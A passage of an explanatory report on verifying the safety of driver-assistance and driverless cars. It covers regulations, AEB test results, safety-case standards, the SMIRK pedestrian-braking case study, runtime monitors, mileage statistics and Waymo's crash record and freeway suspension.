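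Only Regulation 157 lets the driver stop watching the road. The car must stay in its lane and deal with other traffic, and it signals the driver to take over if it reaches the limits of its operational design domain. If the driver does not respond, the car ordinarily waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

The regulation also states which emergencies the car must handle. In its original version, when another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than

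*v*/(2 · 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term is the latest moment for braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows 0.35 seconds for the system to respond. With a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. If the other driver leaves less room than that, a collision does not break this requirement. Like the RSS rules, the formula separates crashes that the car must prevent from crashes that it may not be able to.

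### How current cars perform

American carmakers' main achievement so far is fitting AEB to nearly every vehicle. In 2016, 20 manufacturers voluntarily committed to do so, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December that they had met the last target, which covered heavier pickups and vans of 8,501 to 10,000 pounds. Stellantis was the last to finish.

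The commitment required little braking. A system qualified if it slowed the vehicle by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the target therefore qualified. The Federal Register notes that the vast majority of deaths, injuries and property damage occur in crashes at more than 25 mph, which the commitment does not cover.

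Many current systems do far better. In 2024, IIHS replaced its old test with one at 31, 37 and 43 mph, and added a motorcycle and a lorry trailer to the car target. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* reports good progress overall but persistent trouble with motorcycles. All the vehicles rated "poor" hit a motorcycle target in the middle of the lane in the 31 mph test. A better-rated group all hit it in the 43 mph test, some while still travelling at more than 25 mph. FMVSS 127 would not reveal this weakness, because its vehicle target represents a car.

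Emergency braking has long had trouble in the dark. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that in the first round of IIHS's night tests, no vehicle rated "advanced" avoided an adult walking along the road at a test speed of 37 mph. Most of them did well in the slower tests with high beams but struggled with low beams, and some vehicles in the lowest category hardly braked. IIHS's *Front crash prevention* explains that the score depends on the average speed reduction over three runs. A car that slows substantially but still hits the dummy therefore earns some points, whereas it would fail FMVSS 127.

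These programmes also test situations that the standard leaves out. AAA (2025) drove 2024 and 2025 models at 25 mph towards a dummy in ordinary and high-visibility clothing, by day and at night. In November 2026, Automotive Fleet reported that AAA had tested four 2026 models at junctions. AEB prevented collisions in the standard scenarios, but AAA still found gaps. FMVSS 127 has no junction test, since the vehicle ahead always faces the same way as the car being tested.

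Official US results for lane keeping are scarcer. In December 2024, NHTSA decided to add lane-keeping assistance and pedestrian braking to its consumer ratings, the New Car Assessment Program, from the 2026 model year. NHTSA (2025) later postponed the change by a year. According to NHTSA, the first vehicle to pass both new tests was the 2026 Tesla Model Y built on or after 12 November 2025. Carmakers can sell cars that fail these tests, so the tests put pressure on the industry only if buyers look at the results.

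### Crashes on real roads

From real-world crash records, IIHS estimates that AEB reduces crashes where a car hits the one in front by 50%, and that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%, according to figures cited in the Federal Register. Many of these systems only had to meet the 2016 commitment, but slowing by 10 mph is enough to prevent many low-speed collisions, which are common. The 50% estimate does not show that AEB prevents half of crashes at 80 km/h.

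Studies of this kind usually compare cars that have a system with similar cars that lack it, but the drivers differ too. When a safety feature is optional, cautious people may be more likely to buy it, and they would have had fewer crashes anyway.

In a 2018 study, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared the rates of police-reported single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes for cars with lane departure warning and the same models without it. The rate was 18% lower with the warning, or 11% lower after she adjusted for drivers' age, sex, insurance risk and other factors. Lane departure warning only alerts the driver, so the result does not carry over directly to systems that steer. These systems also help only while they are switched on and can detect the lane lines.

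The AEB figures also count only crashes in which the equipped car hits something. To test the industry's argument about unexpected braking, researchers would have to count how often equipped cars are hit from behind as well, and compare the two kinds of crash at the higher speeds that FMVSS 127 requires.

### What a passed test establishes

Passing an FMVSS 127 test shows that one car avoided one target under conditions chosen to be repeatable. The road is dry, straight and grippy, with a friction coefficient of 1.02. The temperature is between 0 and 40 °C, and there is no rain or fog. The car has its original type of tyres and clean sensors. In daylight tests, it never drives towards a low sun. Apart from the test equipment, nothing stands within 7.4 metres of its path.

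Each condition removes a cause of failure that exists on real roads. Suppose a car passes the test at 80 km/h by braking at 8 m/s² at the last possible moment, 31 metres from the target. If it started braking at the same distance on a wet road, where it could brake at only 5 m/s², it would hit the target at about 49 km/h. Low sun or a dirty lens could also make the car detect the target too late.

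The small number of runs also limits what a pass can show. If a car passes 20 independent runs, its true failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. NHTSA can choose any speed within the permitted ranges, which helps because a carmaker cannot tune the car for a few known speeds.

None of these braking and lane-keeping tests includes a deliberately altered sign, a misleading pattern on the road or an attack on a sensor. FMVSS 127 uses no traffic signs, and any lane lines on the track must be straight and, if there are two, parallel. UN Regulations 79, 152, 157 and 171 also prescribe track tests with ordinary targets and markings, and separate rules cover cybersecurity.

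FMVSS 127 comes closest to such a test by requiring a car to detect malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, and warn the driver. NHTSA's 2026 proposal would add a procedure for checking this. Such a check could catch mud on a camera, but not necessarily a projected pedestrian or a patterned patch on the road, because the camera still works normally in those cases.

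## How are proofs, tests and road records combined into a case for safety?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe throughout its operational design domain. Developers combine proofs, test results and records in it because neither a proof nor a track test can show on its own that a car is safe throughout that domain. For example, the claim that a car stops for stationary vehicles might rest on a proof that 60 metres is enough room to stop, test data on how often the camera detects a vehicle by that distance, and records of how reliably the brakes work.

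### What the standards ask for

| Standard | Cause of harm | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hardware or software malfunctions | Rate each hazard and use stricter methods for the worse ones |
| ISO 21448 | The system works as designed but misjudges a situation | Find such situations and show that the remaining risk is reasonable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An AI component makes errors | Set safety requirements for it, justify its training data and monitor it after release |
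| UL 4600 | Anything that makes a driverless vehicle unsafe | Write a full safety case and have it independently assessed |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Someone attacks the vehicle's electronics | Analyse the threats and reduce the serious ones |
| UN Regulation 155 | The same | Obtain approval for a cybersecurity management system before selling the car |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. At the strictest level, the target is for random hardware faults to cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours. A network that misreads a faded sign can still meet that target, because the misreading is not a hardware fault.

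ISO 21448 fills this gap. UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case must address, and the developer has to supply the argument. The standard sets no pass mark or required number of test miles.

### Is an altered sign a safety or a security problem?

McAfee used a strip of black tape to make two Teslas read a 35 mph sign as 85. These standards divide responsibility for such a misreading awkwardly, because ISO 21448 would cover it if the tape had blown onto the sign but not if someone had stuck it there to cause a crash. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that the standard covers foreseeable misuse but explicitly excludes attacks.

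The security standards only loosely cover attacks on traffic signs, because they mainly concern a vehicle's electronics, software and connections, and a person who alters a sign touches none of these. Regulation 155 does list manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor.

Safety and security analyses also measure risk differently. A safety engineer can estimate how often dirt or damage makes a sign misleading. Deliberate attacks have no such frequency, so a security engineer estimates how much time, skill and equipment an attack takes. Altering a sign with tape rates as very easy. A manufacturer's safety and security departments could each leave the problem to the other, even though both need much the same remedy, a system that reads marked signs correctly or checks them against a map.

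### The SMIRK safety case

Borg's group developed SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, so they could publish a complete safety case for a learned component. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York with six stages and 34 pieces of evidence.

SMIRK's radar detects objects with a time to collision below four seconds. A YOLO detector then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules excludes impossible cases such as flying pedestrians. If every check passes, the car brakes at full force.

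The domain is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line.

The researchers identified two hazards, a missed pedestrian and unnecessary braking. They judged a missed pedestrian more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do almost nothing about sudden unnecessary braking. The requirements therefore allow SMIRK to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but to produce false detections in only 0.1% of images. The safety case would not carry over to a driverless car, which would need a different balance between the two errors.

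The group simulated eight human figures in 616 scenarios each, and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, to represent objects that should not trigger braking. They trained the detector on three of the figures and one shape. Engineers from a company that had not worked on the detector then tested it on 208,884 images of a businesswoman, a child, a road worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had been used in training.

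| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK meets the limit on false detections only with the monitor, but with the monitor it fails the last requirement. Borg and colleagues still count that requirement as met because their results table uses a limit of 3%, while the written requirement allows only 1%.

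The group then tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and none of the shapes, and it avoided 23 of the 25 collisions. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. The short distance does not fully explain this, because a car that braked at 8 m/s² from the start would have slowed to about 12 km/h.

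### Who the monitor rejected

Within 80 metres, the monitor removed 307 false detections and added 2,762 misses. The test images exaggerate this imbalance, because 97% of them contain a pedestrian. However, about half of the detector's false detections were children it had found but outlined badly, and braking for them would have been correct.

More troubling, one figure, the road worker, accounts for 2,546 (92%) of the additional misses. The training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably treated work clothing as unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues discuss the detector's weaker results for distant children but not this pattern.

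SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object that it has rejected once, so if the monitor rejects the road worker in the first image, the car never brakes for that person. The system tests were unlikely to reveal this. The monitor rejected about 3.8% of the road worker's images, and the worker appeared in four scenarios, which the group ran twice with slightly different values. If rejections were spread evenly, there would be about a 74% chance that none of the eight runs showed the failure.

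The simulator limits the evidence further. Its scenes contain only what someone has scripted, so the detector was never exposed to the bins, bushes and shadows of a real road. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. SMIRK also brakes fully at four seconds to collision, which at 70 km/h is 78 metres from the pedestrian. At 8 m/s² the car needs only 24 metres to stop, so on a real road many drivers would consider the braking a false alarm.

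### Handing over to a simpler controller

SMIRK's monitor can only prevent braking, whereas a monitor in runtime assurance can also take control away from the main system. A complex controller, perhaps a neural network, drives most of the time. The monitor checks for unfamiliar input and for states close to the limit of what a simpler, verified controller can handle. If it detects either, the simpler controller takes over and, for example, stops the car. As with barrier filters and fail-safe manoeuvres, engineers have to verify the monitor and the simpler controller, but not the complex one.

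The switch has to happen early enough for the simple controller to stop the car safely. Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s, the monitor needs one second to detect a problem, and the simple controller brakes at 4 m/s². The car covers 25 metres before the switch and 78 while stopping, so it always needs 103 metres of free road ahead. If only 60 metres are known to be free, it must stay below about 66 km/h.

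False alarms are the other difficulty. On the SMIRK test images, the monitor rejected every cube and pyramid, but it also rejected 1.8% of the images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian within 80 metres. The rain detector tested on simulated braking caught every unfamiliar approach and raised at most two false alarms in 108 familiar ones, but almost half of the approaches in that test were unfamiliar. If only one approach in 1,000 were unfamiliar, a rate of two false alarms per 108 familiar approaches would make about 19 of every 20 alarms false. In a driverless car, each false alarm could cause an unnecessary stop in traffic.

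A monitor of this kind also misses some attacks. A convincing false speed-limit sign looks like the training data, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the simple controller uses the same camera, it receives the same false information. Guan and colleagues list runtime safety assurance among the open challenges for learned driving systems.

### How many miles are enough?

A developer could instead let the cars drive and count the deaths. Suppose a fleet has a true rate of *r* deaths per mile and drives *m* miles. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is

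*P* = *e*^(−*rm*).

To claim with 95% confidence that it is no worse than a benchmark, a fleet must drive far enough without a death that a fleet at the benchmark rate would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. If *r* is the benchmark rate in deaths per mile and *m* is the number of miles driven, *rm* must be at least 3. For a benchmark of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, *m* must be at least 250 million miles.

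A single death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles, and two deaths raise it to 525 million. Showing that a fleet is at least twice as safe as the benchmark takes 500 million miles without a death. A fleet that is truly 20% safer would need around five billion miles for a 50% chance of showing that it is safer at all.

The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant. Each software update changes the driver, so a long record describes mainly earlier versions.

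### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, is the first to reach such distances. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the first two rows follow from its published reductions:

| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
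|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The total exceeds 250 million miles, but it does not complete the calculation above because the top row combines deaths with serious injuries. One death among the three crashes would raise the requirement to 395 million miles. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a fleet that drives mostly in cities.

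The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain three crashes when 58 were expected, and the true reduction is probably at least 85%. The figure for all injuries depends partly on a correction for crashes by human drivers that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Rear-end crashes showed the least improvement and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. These figures count crashes where the Waymo was hit together with those where it hit someone else, so they cannot show whether unexpected braking contributed.

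An independent study reached a similar conclusion with a smaller estimate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

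The study also has limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo did not operate driverless cars on freeways during the study period, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Robotaxis also often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are exposed. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

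### The freeway suspension

Waymo's own benchmark excludes freeways too, and its cars had problems on them in November 2026. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways until it shows that it has fixed the problem.

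*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had taken corrective steps. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas.

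The suspension is consistent with the crash record, because a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds miles to the total but no crash. To detect such a hazard, a regulator has to count dangerous events as well as injuries.

The incident also weakens the mileage formula's assumption that failures are independent. Three cars entered one closure, presumably because they ran the same software. A software error can recur in every car in a fleet that encounters the same situation, whereas human drivers make different mistakes.

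### Rare and deliberate failures

An average is also little help in judging how the cars handle situations they have rarely encountered. Suppose a pattern of light and shadow that occurs once in a billion miles makes the cars miss a pedestrian. A fleet that has driven 271 million miles has a 76% chance of never having encountered it. At that frequency, the defect would barely affect the average even if it killed someone every time.

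An attacker who knows the pattern can put it beside a busy crossing, where hundreds of robotaxis may pass in a day. The frequency of one in a billion miles then no longer applies. If nobody altered a sign along the 271 million miles, the record contains no evidence about altered signs. Attack tests and certified defences have to supply that evidence, within the limits already described.

### UN rules built on the safety case

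Waymo says it uses its safety framework and safety case to judge, before each release, whether its cars are safe enough, and later checks both against crash data. It does not claim that its crash record settles the question.

New international rules take a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their simulations are credible, record safety data in the car and report on performance after release. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

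These rules differ from the older regulations for braking and lane keeping, which set specific limits. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the working group said the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. A fixed set of tests could hardly cover everything a driverless car will meet. But under this approach inspectors must judge the quality of an argument, and they may disagree. The forum's experts were still drafting guidance for a September meeting on how to interpret the rules.

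The rules exist in two versions. One is UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), under which authorities approve a vehicle before sale. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country must put into its own law (Sidley, 2026). Having two versions probably explains the conflicting start dates. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, which fits the usual delay of about half a year for a UN Regulation.

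### Who checks the argument?

The main objection to company safety cases is that the people who write them want the product to pass. The best-known warning is the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed its safety case the year before. An official review found that those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had treated the safety case as paperwork instead of using it to look for hazards.

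Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues that a lower overall death rate is not enough if a car drives negligently or shifts risk onto particular groups, such as pedestrians. In a small example of such a shift, SMIRK stayed under its overall limit for missed pedestrians while one kind of pedestrian, the road worker, bore almost all the additional risk.

Outsiders can find that pattern, and the discrepancy between 1% and 3%, only because Borg's group published the requirements, results and data. Companies have reasons to be less open. The group's industrial partners were highly reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply liability, even though the system will only ever run in a simulator. The group therefore had to remove most of the record of which partner contributed what.

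Independent assessors can examine confidential evidence, but the public then has to trust the assessor. Crash data provide an outside check only if companies also publish how far their cars have driven. IIHS found that only Waymo did so voluntarily, which made it impossible to calculate its competitors' crash rates. David Harkey, the institute's president, said current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.
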